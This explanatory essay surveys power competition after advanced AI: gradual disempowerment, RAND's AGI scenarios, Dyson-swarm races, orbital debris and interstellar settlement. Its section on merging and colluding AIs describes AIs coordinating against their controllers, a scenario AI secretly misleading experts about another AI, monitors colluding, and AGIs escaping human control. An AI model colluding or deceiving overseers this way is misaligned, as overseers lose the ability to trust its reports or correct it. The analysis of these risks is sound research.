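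Companies might also have less reason to race. If nobody could gain a decisive advantage, a developer that finished a few months late would lose some customers but keep its independence, so it could spend more time on safety testing. The AI Futures scenario instead assumes that close competition leaves every company afraid to slow down. Both effects are plausible, because a smaller prize reduces the pressure to race while closer rivals increase it. Even ordinary commercial rewards may be enough to make a company skimp on safety.

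Defences that can stop a hostile AI from seizing power can also stop a friendly AI from removing the hostile ones. People would then have to live with dangerous systems indefinitely. The LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments, "but not indefinitely" unless those AIs found new ways to coordinate.

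### Losing control without a winner

People could lose power even if no AI defeated the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human labour. Companies need workers, who can strike, and consumers, who can shop elsewhere. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all this work, institutions could ignore people without harming themselves.

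Competition would push companies to let AI make decisions. A company that did so could act faster than one that waited for human approval, and the slower company might go out of business. AI workers can also be copied cheaply, while training a person takes years. As people came to expect AI to take over a profession, fewer would train for it, and companies would then depend on AI even more. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners could together produce a world that few of them would have chosen.

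In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output and labour earns about 60 percent of it. If the labour share fell towards zero, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay comfortable through investments or government payments but no longer decide what purposes the economy serves. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people cannot afford basic necessities even though the economy is booming.

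Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which could keep voters from taxing the companies and sharing the money. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also depend less on its citizens and might stop listening to them. This argument is strongest for the later stages, when people have already lost most of their economic power. Earlier, voters would still have that power, and rising unemployment would give them a reason to use it.

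*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that forecasts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted AI progress. A financial crash, a war or a political backlash could interrupt that progress and might give people time to change the rules. But if progress continued, there might be no obvious moment to resist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a danger with no single responsible agent or defining event. Deterrence and sabotage, the usual ways to stop a rising power, would therefore lack a clear target.

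Some writers expect competition not only to take decisions away from people but also to eliminate every AI that spends resources on anything except growth, including any that care about humans. Millidge doubts this, because competition among living things has produced enormous variety, even among plankton in a nearly uniform ocean. He argues that kindness and fairness evolved because cooperative groups outcompete others. Competing AIs might develop such values too.

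Millidge adds that such values tend to develop only when participants have roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and a memory of who has cheated before. Trillions of AIs might meet these conditions among themselves, but people who were far weaker and slower might not. The AIs could then treat one another fairly while having no practical reason to include humans. He suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part in AI society more directly, but the technology might arrive too late.

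### AIs that merge or collude

A world with many AIs might not have many powers. Millidge argues that empires stop growing mainly because rulers cannot trust their subordinates. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province has to worry that the general will come back to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and exchange thoughts with it directly instead of relying on written orders, which would remove one of the oldest limits on the size of a state.

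Different AIs might also merge. If they could inspect each other's code and memories, they would find it harder to lie and easier to agree on shared goals. Each AI that joined would make the group stronger and give the rest more reason to join, as in Bostrom's example of a moral code that spreads until it governs everyone. Millidge thinks this could very possibly end in a singleton. He also thinks such a singleton would have broader values than one that won by force, since every AI would demand a say before joining. Humans would have a say only if some of the AIs represented them.

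A merger might not last. Copies that worked apart long enough could develop different goals, and some might reproduce at the group's expense, which Millidge compares to cancer. AIs could also combine for one task and separate afterwards.

Collusion is easier than a full merger, because the AIs only have to coordinate against the people who are supposed to control them. Collusion would be particularly dangerous if companies used AIs to monitor one another. In the AI Futures scenario, Elara-3 reports honestly on Agent-4, but Deep-2, which is secretly allied with Agent-4, misleads the Chinese experts who ask for its opinion. Ten companies that each believed they controlled an independent AI might be facing a single power.

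The ability to make binding agreements could therefore help people by giving AIs less reason to attack first. It could also harm people, because AIs that trusted one another completely could divide the world without asking anyone.

### RAND's eight scenarios

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) describes a wider set of possible outcomes. Pavel and colleagues drafted scenarios from published work, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their probability. In four scenarios, development is decentralised, with several actors racing closely to build AGI, and in four it is centralised, with one actor leading.

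| Result | Decentralised development | Centralised development |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies share AGI and restrict rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: Washington controls the best AGI and decides who may use it |
| American adversaries gain power | *Cold War 2*: China catches up, and the two countries compete for influence | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI strengthens China's government while unrest weakens the United States |
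| Both sides lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI spreads to companies, criminals and many states | *The AGI Coup*: AGIs escape human control and work together |
| AGI development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling permanently behind and turns to military force |

In the decentralised scenarios, the outcome depends largely on how expensive AGI is. If only large companies and rich states can afford it, the result may resemble the Cold War. If it is cheap, governments cannot stop it from spreading and must deal with hackers, terrorists and hostile states at the same time. Even if several actors have AGI, a balance of power is not guaranteed, since the coalition of democracies steadily pulls ahead of its rivals.

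In the centralised scenarios, more depends on who leads and whether they can control their AI. *The New '90s* assumes that AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control rather than let the technology spread. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind. *Authoritarian Advantage* assumes that AGI would improve surveillance and give dictators the honest advice that frightened officials withhold.

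In *The AGI Coup*, several companies build the AGIs, which become one power only by colluding, so the scenario fits awkwardly into this half. Pavel and colleagues say that early research shows language models can collude, but that nobody has shown collusion near the scale the scenario requires. They add that people might also voluntarily hand power to AI to make society more efficient, which would resemble gradual disempowerment.

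The even split between the halves results from the table's design and does not mean the two kinds of outcome are equally likely. The interviewees were mostly AI experts, so the scenarios may give too much weight to technology and too little to politics. Pavel and colleagues consider the degree of centralisation perhaps the most important factor, and they think governments can influence it through research funding, international rules and export controls on chips. Strict export controls would make *The Wild Frontier* less likely, but in *Mushroom Cloud Computing* they are one reason China turns to force.

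## A race for the Sun's energy

Rivals that fail to defeat one another on Earth might keep competing in space, because almost all the available energy is there. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches Earth. A power that captured even a small part of the rest could run far more machines than everyone on Earth combined. It might outgrow its rivals this way without attacking anyone.

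### Three stages of competition

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, actors compete for Earth's resources, using superintelligence or machines that can copy themselves. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody dominates the solar system either, they compete for the galaxy. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30 percent, and the contest for the galaxy almost none.

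These personal estimates put the chance that the future is not settled on Earth at 30 percent, and imply that it would then almost always be settled within the solar system. Stone is unsure whether one actor would win a contest for the Sun, and accepts that several might share it peacefully. The 30 percent is therefore not the chance that somebody seizes the Sun, since a lasting treaty could also settle the future.

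Stone thinks the contest for the Sun could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI transforms robotics. In one illustrative story, one or two companies dominate asteroid mining. One of them starts turning asteroid metal into solar panels, which power more mining to supply metal for more panels. Its existing equipment and claims give it a lead of about five years, and nobody can launch enough machinery from Earth to catch up.

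### How a swarm would build itself

The company in the story is building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors do not have to form a rigid shell, and each one produces power as soon as it is in place. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known plan. It examines how easily a civilisation could spread through the universe, and uses the swarm to power the launch of the civilisation's probes.

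In their plan, robots land on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw rock and metal into space. Factories there turn the material into collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury so that the launchers can throw up more. Armstrong and Sandberg make these assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors becomes useful power.
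- A tenth of that power goes into launching material, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
- Half of the material is good enough for collectors.
- Making the collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions the robots take Mercury completely apart in 31 years and 85 days, and the last collectors start working about five years later. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

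Most of the mining happens at the very end. Armstrong and Sandberg write only that most of the mass leaves in the last four years, while Stone puts the share at 99 percent. Their assumptions allow a check. A square metre of collector near Mercury receives about 9,000 watts, enough to launch roughly a tonne of material a year. Half of that tonne becomes about 135 square metres of new collector, five years later. If the total area grows at a steady rate *r* per year, then

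*r* = 135*e*^(−5*r*).

The solution is about 0.98, so the swarm would double roughly every eight and a half months, and the launchers would lift about 98 percent of the material in the last four years. Mercury's gravity would weaken as the planet shrank, which would bring that share closer to Stone's 99 percent.

Stone also writes that 0.1 percent of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but this figure is wrong. At one-third efficiency, 0.1 percent of a swarm would supply about 1.3 × 10^23 watts. That is more than six billion times the roughly 20 trillion watts people now use, but only about 700,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Stone's figure may come from comparing a complete swarm with that sunlight, which does give a factor of about 700 million.

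Stone is right, however, that an actor with 0.1 percent of a swarm is at least 80 percent of the way to finishing it, measured in time. The remaining thousandfold growth takes ten doublings, or about seven of the 36 years.

### What it costs to catch up

Because growth is so fast, a rival that starts late may have to invest much more. In Stone's example, a company or country spends $500 million to start a swarm. Four years later its collectors cover 80 times their original area, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it.

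The multiplication is correct, but the factor of 80 doesn't follow from Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. At their steady growth rate, the number of collectors grows about 51-fold in four years, so matching them would cost the rival $26 billion. The cost would be even lower at the beginning of the project. Collectors take five years to make, so after four years the first mover would have only its original panels, which the rival could match for $500 million.

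Faster manufacturing would give the first mover a much larger lead. If making and placing the collectors took one year, the first mover would have about 450,000 times its original collector area after four years, and matching that at the original price would cost $225 trillion. Stone has experimented with different manufacturing times, which may explain the figure of 80. Nobody has made a solar collector from Mercury or an asteroid, so the cost of catching up is very uncertain.

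A reader of Stone's argument proposed a much quicker schedule. A colony of 10^9 kilograms would need about 46.5 doublings to absorb Mercury, which has a mass of roughly 10^23 kilograms. At one doubling a month, that would take just under four years. Mercury's actual mass is 3.3 times larger, which adds less than two months.

The arithmetic is right, but the starting colony would weigh a million tonnes, while all the payload launched into orbit in 2024 weighed about 2,000 tonnes. A thousand-tonne colony would be more realistic and would need only ten more months. The doubling time therefore matters far more than the first investment. Stone suspects that advanced robots could turn asteroid material into collectors within days or weeks, but that a shortage of something else, such as computer chips or propellant, might slow them down.

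### Heat

Mercury might melt before the robots finished taking it apart. By the end of the 31 years, the collectors would be beaming a large fraction of the Sun's output at a small planet, and much of it would become heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the Sun's full output would heat the surface to about 97,000 kelvin. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000.

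The launchers' power use would therefore have to stop growing, and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* puts that point about two decades into the schedule. If half the energy lifted material and the other half became heat, keeping the surface at 4,000 kelvin would stretch the remaining work to about 53 years. At 2,000 kelvin it would take about 850 years. Burying the heat would not help for long, because at full power the whole planet would melt within hours.

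This is a strong objection to the 31-year schedule, but a weaker one to the idea that a first mover could become dominant. At 2,000 kelvin, the operation on Mercury would already use almost seven million times as much power as humanity does today, and an actor with that much energy would hardly need the rest of Mercury to become dominant.

The builder could also use less metal or find it elsewhere. If the collectors were a thousandth of a millimetre thick instead of half a millimetre, a full swarm would need about 14 percent of the asteroid belt's material. Even at the original thickness, the belt could supply more than a thousandth of a full swarm. Asteroids are also cold, small and far apart, so they shed heat more easily than a planet. Stone thinks they are a more plausible source than Mercury, and guesses that a full swarm would then take 20 to 60 years.

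### Making a lead permanent, or creating one

Davidson's Forethought essay on outgrowing the world distinguishes two ways space could affect the balance of power. It could make an existing lead permanent, or it could create a new one.

The case for permanence is stronger. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. On Earth, that lead would fade once its growth stopped. But if each country claims a share of the solar system in proportion to its output, the leader will get 90 percent while it is still ahead, and it will still own that share after others copy its technology. This argument doesn't require any special advantage for arriving first.

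Space would create a lead only if a country took a larger share of its resources than it had of the world economy. Davidson asks whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system. Other countries would have strong reason to prevent this, since they could see that they were about to become powerless. The leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. Davidson finds it plausible that the first mover could take nearly everything, but leaves the question open.

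Much depends on how the head start compares with the doubling time. Suppose the first mover makes a share *s* of everybody's initial investment and starts *L* months before the rest, and all the swarms double every *D* months until the material runs out. At that point, the first mover's collectors outnumber all the others' by a ratio of

*s*/(1 − *s*) × 2^(*L*/*D*).

The table shows the share of all collectors it ends up with if nobody interferes.

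| Head start | 20% of investment, doubling every 8.5 months | 20% of investment, doubling monthly | 60% of investment, doubling every 8.5 months | 60% of investment, doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21% | 33% | 62% | 75% |
| 6 months | 29% | 94% | 71% | 99% |
| 12 months | 40% | 99.9% | 80% | 99.98% |

If swarms of solar collectors double every eight and a half months, a year's head start improves a country's position but does not give it all the collectors. If they double monthly, even a minor power that starts six months early could end up with nearly all of them. A late starter cannot catch up later, as it could on Earth, because by then there is no metal left to mine.

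But a head start that valuable might never occur. If waiting a year meant losing the solar system, every government that understood this would start as soon as it could. The fastest growth in the table would therefore produce the most urgent race, and probably the smallest gaps between the competitors. A long head start is more likely if rivals misjudge the technology, are busy with a crisis on Earth, or cannot see what the first mover is doing.

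Stone gives several reasons why others might not see the first mover's project. The first mover could pass for an ordinary mining company for years. Its collectors might be only millimetres thick and hard to spot edge-on, and it could work on the far side of the Sun. Even so, Stone gives only about a 20 percent chance that somebody could hide a project this way, and then not for long. A large swarm would give off waste heat, which infrared telescopes could detect.

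Actors that started building swarms of solar collectors at the same time might still not share the Sun peacefully. One could place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rivals'. The rivals could respond by moving theirs closer still, until the collectors could no longer get rid of their heat. Stone thinks this could favour whoever had the best design and make a lasting balance less likely.

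### Whether Earth would settle the matter first

Machines that can build more machines in space could presumably do so on Earth too, where factories, power lines and repair crews already exist. A country might therefore win through superexponential growth on Earth before anybody had built much of a swarm, and space would then only add to its resources.

The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 8,700 times as much power as people use, so energy use could double just over 13 times before matching it. If output doubled every year and energy use rose with it, a country would have at most 13 years to pull ahead before energy became scarce. If output doubled every month, the country would have about one year. Waste heat would probably make the limit on energy use lower. Several countries could still be nearly even when they reached it, particularly if technology had spread between them.

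Stone also thinks a country that was behind on Earth could overtake the leader by putting far more of its economy into space. The leader might spend its resources on defence or consumption and see no reason to pay for collectors that would take decades to matter. But the leader would have better AI, more rockets and more factories, so it could probably copy the plan once it noticed. Stone concedes that a superintelligence on Earth might defeat the owner of a swarm run by less capable AI.

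The technology is also very immature. Companies such as Karman+ and AstroForge have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, but nobody has an automated mine in space, let alone one that can copy itself. One critic of Stone's timeline compares today's space industry with a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. Combining the separate research efforts might take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to keep secret. Superintelligence could greatly speed up the design work, but the machines would still have to survive years of radiation and dust, and some of their faults would appear only over time.

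A swarm's owner would also have to turn energy into control over people. Stone suggests lasers or high-speed projectiles, but says it is unclear exactly how the owner would defeat a rival. Nuclear deterrence might work poorly against an AI whose hardware was spread around the Sun, because the AI might not need to protect anything on Earth. But in its first years, a swarm would be a small group of fragile machines that any major space power could probably destroy.

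### Sealing off space with debris

A first mover could extend its lead by stopping others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, examines whether it could do this by filling low Earth orbit with debris. The first mover would send out machines that could support and copy themselves, then release huge numbers of metal pellets behind them. While its rivals were delayed, it would take control of the solar system.

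Debris currently poses little danger to rockets. Moorhouse estimates about one mission-ending collision for every two million launches beyond orbit, because a rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. Accidental collisions between satellites could greatly increase the danger by producing fragments that hit more satellites, a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome. Even in his pessimistic case, 78 percent of launches would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28 percent more.

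Deliberate debris could do far more damage. If a rocket would hit *E* lethal fragments on average, its chance of getting through is *e*^(−*E*). If *E* is 10, about 15,000 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. If *E* is 100, no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Moorhouse estimates that these two cases would require 6,000 and 60,000 tons of debris, assuming pellets of the most damaging size and no shielding.

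Both figures appear to be ten times too low. The note converts 580 million kilograms to 58,000 tons, but the correct figure is 580,000 metric tons. By Moorhouse's formula, an average of ten hits would require about 60,000 tons, or roughly 400 launches of SpaceX's Starship carrying 150 tons each. Launching that mass would cost about $60 billion at $1,000 per kilogram, or a little over $1 billion if launch prices fell by 23 percent a year for 15 years, as he projects.

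Money would therefore not be the main obstacle. Moorhouse expects the amount of debris actually required to be 10 to 1,000 times larger than his worst-case figures, and shielding could raise it further. At orbital speeds, a thin sheet of foil can shatter or vaporise a small fragment and spread its energy over a wider area. The International Space Station uses layered shields that work this way. Rockets carry little of this protection because they have hardly needed it.

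The first mover also could not launch thousands of tons of sand or pellets in secret. Other countries could respond by bombing the launch sites or quickly sending up spacecraft of their own. Those spacecraft would only have to delay the first mover's machines until others could follow, not build a rival swarm.

Launching the debris from the Moon would make it harder to stop by force, and the Moon's weaker gravity would save energy. But the debris would have to slow down to settle into a low orbit, perhaps by skimming Earth's atmosphere 10 to 20 times on orbits of about ten days each. That would give everyone else three to six months to respond. Loose sand could not steer during those passes, so most of it would burn up or stay in the wrong orbit. Spacecraft could carry the sand into place, but the attacker would then need nearly as many of them as for a launch from Earth.

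Forethought thinks it unlikely that debris could close off space. Debris would be much more effective at destroying satellites, including those that detect missile launches and check compliance with arms control treaties. Losing them could make a nuclear first strike more tempting. Moorhouse recommends inspecting payloads to prevent this, and thinks inspections would be fairly easy to arrange.

### American dominance in launches

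Interceptors could block launches more selectively than debris could. An orbital missile defence system that can destroy missiles as they climb could in principle also destroy rockets carrying satellites. The defender would have the advantage of height, and a small hit is enough to destroy an accelerating rocket. But its interceptors would have to cover the whole planet, while a rival could launch many rockets at once from one place and overwhelm the few interceptors overhead.

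The United States may soon be able to try. In a November 2026 podcast summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Davidson and the physicist Avi Parrack discuss how SpaceX could give the country about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They also discuss the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile defence project, and whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" behind it. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, blinding them with ground-based lasers, or attacking American launch sites.

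Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but hold back from using it. Rivals would then be free to launch, but they would know that the United States could change its mind. If the same interceptors could stop nuclear missiles, they would also threaten Russia's and China's deterrents long before anyone started building a swarm.

A country with 99 percent of launches could still end up with less of the solar system than a rival that started earlier. If swarms doubled monthly, a rival with 1 percent of the initial investment and a one-year head start would end up with about 98 percent of the collectors. Launch capacity would matter most in the years before machines could copy themselves, or as a means of stopping rivals. It would also let a country test more designs and gain more experience with robots in space. ForeWord lists these among the possible first-mover advantages,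 along with scarce orbital positions and the use of material that never has to leave Earth.

China might pull ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion because it has a larger manufacturing base than the United States. Davidson and Parrack consider whether an American lead in space could make up for this. It might if space industry could soon grow without parts from Earth. If it still needed those parts, the country with more factories would have an advantage in space too.

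### Data centres in orbit

AI developers have their own reason to move into space: they want cheaper power for their chips. A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets stronger sunlight than one on the ground, and gets it almost all the time. On 1 October, Google put its first test satellite for this purpose into orbit on a SpaceX rocket. It built the satellite with the company Planet as part of Project Suncatcher (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*).

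The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's AI chips, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The chips will run a small language model for only 15 minutes at a time, because the satellite has trouble getting rid of their heat. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the experiments will last a year.

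SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls an AI developer, has larger plans. In June it revealed AI1, a 150-kilowatt satellite that would run AI models in low Earth orbit and radiate its heat into space. The economics are still unproven, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026) reports that computing in orbit could begin by 2027.

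The business case for orbital data centres depends mainly on launch prices. In Forethought's *will we put data centers in space*, a podcast summary, Parrack argues that the centres need Starship to cut the price to about $100 per kilogram or less. He thinks cooling may not be a major problem. One reader gave less than a 5 percent chance that prices would fall that far by 2032.

If Parrack is right about the price, SpaceX could gain power over its competitors in AI, because space would become the cheapest place to add computing power and only SpaceX would have the rockets to get there. Google already depends on SpaceX to launch its test satellite. SpaceX could charge rival developers more, make them wait or keep the capacity for Musk's own AI. The American government could intervene, but a foreign developer would have no such protection. Putting chips in orbit could also make a model harder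 to steal and easier to destroy, which would affect rivals' ability to carry out a threat of sabotage.

These satellites are far from a Dyson swarm. A thousandth of a swarm would produce as much power as about 800 million billion AI1 satellites. Reaching that number from a single satellite would take about 60 doublings, or five years at one doubling a month. The larger difference is that these satellites cannot build more of themselves, so workers on Earth have to build each one. Orbital data centres could still pay for the rockets, radiators and robots that an early swarm would need, and give their owners years of practice.

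### What the law allows

Nothing in current space law clearly forbids an actor from building a Dyson swarm. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space, whether by use, occupation or any other means. But an actor could build and own a swarm without claiming territory, and the treaty sets no limit on how much metal and sunlight, or how many orbits, one actor may use.

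Mining is more controversial. Some lawyers argue that the treaty's ban on appropriation covers it. The United States disagrees, and a 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract from asteroids. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States has persuaded many countries to sign, take the same position. China has not signed them. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx missions also set small precedents for ownership, since both brought back asteroid material and few people objected when the agencies kept it.

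Each step towards a swarm therefore has some legal support, though nobody wrote the rules with a swarm in mind. A company may mine an asteroid, make panels from the metal and put them in orbit around the Sun, where probes already run on solar power. The treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so its home country could stop the company. Other countries could protest, but no international body has the power to divide up the asteroids or the sunlight.

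The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional ones, so a country could legally deploy interceptors capable of blocking a rival's launches. Using them against another country's peaceful spacecraft would be much harder to justify.

Stone wants governments to write more inclusive rules for asteroid mining, solar power in space and self-replicating machines, because the rules for a swarm will probably develop from these. Davidson and Parrack discuss whether a wider bargain between the United States and China should include control of space. The two countries could, for example, agree in advance on shares of the Sun's energy and inspect each other's launches. They would have to settle the deal before one side had clearly won.

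## Settlement of other stars

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross it. At such distances, it would be hard for one power to conquer stars that another already held. But it would also be hard to catch a power that was far ahead, or to overrule one that had no rivals when it left the solar system.

### What sets the pace

A power could settle a star by sending a single machine that copies itself and builds everything else from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. As a precedent, they cite the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to produce more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design for a self-copying probe. Human passengers would make a craft heavier and slower, and nobody could send hundreds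 of crews expecting to lose most of them.

Electromagnetic guns or lasers near the Sun would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel only to stop at its destination. That fuel would still make up nearly all of its mass. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for sending 30-gram machines to every galaxy within range, using launchers powered by a complete Dyson swarm.

| Braking engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies in range | Time to power all launches |
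|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fusion case gives *Eternity in six hours* its title. With 500-tonne machines, the same launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider engine efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the plan. A probe must carry fuel to slow down the rest of its fuel, so a small loss of efficiency can add a lot to the launch mass. By their formula, halving the efficiency of a fission engine would raise the launch mass from about 31 tonnes to about 9,600. At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they propose launching 40 probes at each galaxy to get one through. The number of probes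 needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. Ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes for each of the farthest galaxies.

Settling our galaxy requires less speed. At half the speed of light, sending two fission probes to every star in the Milky Way would take about six weeks of a swarm's output, and the last probes would arrive after roughly 150,000 years. At a tenth of the speed of light, the last would take up to 750,000 years to arrive, but the launches would need little more than a second of the swarm's output. Each slow probe would weigh only 0.4 kilograms at launch, though nobody knows how to build a fission engine that small. Dust is much thicker inside the galaxy than between galaxies, so the faster fleet might need many spare probes.

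### Who controls departures

Stone argues that whoever controls the Sun's energy would also control who leaves the solar system. Suppose one actor sends a craft to build a swarm at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another builds a swarm around the Sun. Without a swarm to launch it, the craft would be unlikely to arrive in much less than a century. Meanwhile, the actor at the Sun could finish its swarm and send faster probes to thousands of stars. It could also block the lasers pushing its rival's craft. If the craft also needed a laser to slow down, blocking that laser would make it fly past its destination.

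The smaller a self-copying machine can be, the less control the swarm gives its owner. Launching a 500-tonne machine at a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about nine years, so few actors could do it without a swarm. A 30-gram machine would need only four days' output from a large power station. If machines can be that small, the swarm's owner would have to find and stop every small launcher in the solar system to keep control.

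Armstrong and Sandberg expect a dominant power to worry about groups escaping to distant galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, a group that left fast enough could get permanently out of reach. The dominant power might therefore send "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the galaxies.

If several powers can launch probes to other stars, the richest has the advantage. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers groups that can convert matter entirely into energy. A group that turns a share *f* of its matter into probes and the rest into launch energy can send the probes at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. If the richer group uses 30 percent of its matter for probes, they travel at 95 percent of light speed. A group with half as much matter would have to use 60 percent to send the same number, and its probes would travel at 80 percent of light speed. Over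 50,000 light years, the richer group's probes would arrive about 10,000 years earlier.

The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good stars. The richer group could do the same if it found out, so the poorer one would benefit from secrecy. Dust and radiation limit how fast any probe can safely travel. Once both groups reach that limit, extra resources no longer make probes arrive earlier, and several powers could each claim some of the stars.

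A head start matters less for distant stars than it did in the race for the Sun. Raising a probe's speed from 50 to 51 percent of light speed would save about two months on the way to Alpha Centauri, but almost 2,000 years on a journey of 50,000 light years. A group aiming for the far side of the galaxy could therefore wait centuries for a slightly better probe and still arrive sooner. Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might delay until their technology stopped improving, at which point the richest would win. The others would have reason to leave early and in secret.

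### Why defence might win

Whether the first arrivals could keep their stars depends on the offence–defence balance. An attacker's fastest weapon is a laser, which arrives without warning because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker firing at a system 100 light years away sees it as it was a century ago, and the beam takes another century to get there. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that had changed its orbit at random could be anywhere in a huge volume of space.

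Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they travel slower than light, so a defender who saw the launch would have time to prepare.

| Distance | Age of a laser's targeting information on arrival | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 8.8 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 11 years | 1 year |
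| 50,000 light years | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender could also deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Changing its sideways speed by three centimetres a second a year before impact would make it miss by 1,000 kilometres. The projectile could steer back, so the defender would have to blind its sensors or keep pushing it until its fuel ran out. Even so, sending a beam of light a short distance takes far fewer resources than accelerating a heavy object across light years.

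An invasion fleet would have the hardest task. To slow down, it would have to point a bright exhaust at the defenders, which could reveal its approach. It would then have to fight an established industry with only what it had carried. If the attack did some damage, the defenders could rebuild with nearby material. The power that sent the fleet would not see the result until light from the target system reached it.

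Stone guesses that a star system with a Dyson swarm could hold off an equal attacker by using a fifth of its energy, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. No calculation supports the figure. The guess rests on the advantages above and on a field of debris around the system, which would absorb the first shots and warn the defender to move its collectors. However, the debris could warn only of projectiles, because the flash from a laser hitting it would reach the defender no sooner than the beam.

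Millidge reaches a similar conclusion by analysing a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies. Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, describes lasers that could focus 10^35 watts on one target. He says this would destroy Earth in a few microseconds, but his own figures give about a millisecond. Millidge thinks even these lasers would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog" against a civilisation that had scattered across its galaxy.

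That analysis depends on both sides having invented everything useful, and on the defender having prepared for war. Defenders would remove the hydrogen from their stars and spread it among billions of moving habitats. They would treat anything that still orbited a star, including a Dyson swarm, as expendable. Spreading out would waste some energy and slow communication between computers that work best close together. Millidge also expects neighbouring star systems to be much more evenly matched than galaxies, because targeting information would be only years or centuries old. His work therefore supports Stone's ratio less than their shared conclusion suggests.

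Even a ratio of one to five would protect a system only from attackers of similar size, since an empire with six swarms could overwhelm a defender with one. The war might also be worth the resources it used, because a captured star could supply energy for billions of years. Sandberg gives a better reason to expect restraint, which is that a defender about to lose could destroy its own resources so that the invader would gain nothing. The threat would not stop an attacker who wanted its enemy dead for ideological reasons, or one who doubted that the defender would carry it out.

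### Exceptions

A newly settled system would be much easier to take. The first arrivals might be only a few years ahead of the next group and would have no debris field or large lasers. Stone expects fights between individual spacecraft to favour the attacker, and thinks the settlers might stay vulnerable for about 20 years, until they had built an early swarm. Most of the fighting over the galaxy could therefore happen within decades of each landing, even if peace followed for billions of years.

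Living populations are also fragile. An attacker could spray radiation across a wide area and give everyone cancer without having to hit any particular target. Stone doubts that this would win a war, because the AI systems running the swarm would survive and could retaliate. But the people would still get cancer, and this vulnerability gives powers made up of machines a large advantage over human ones.

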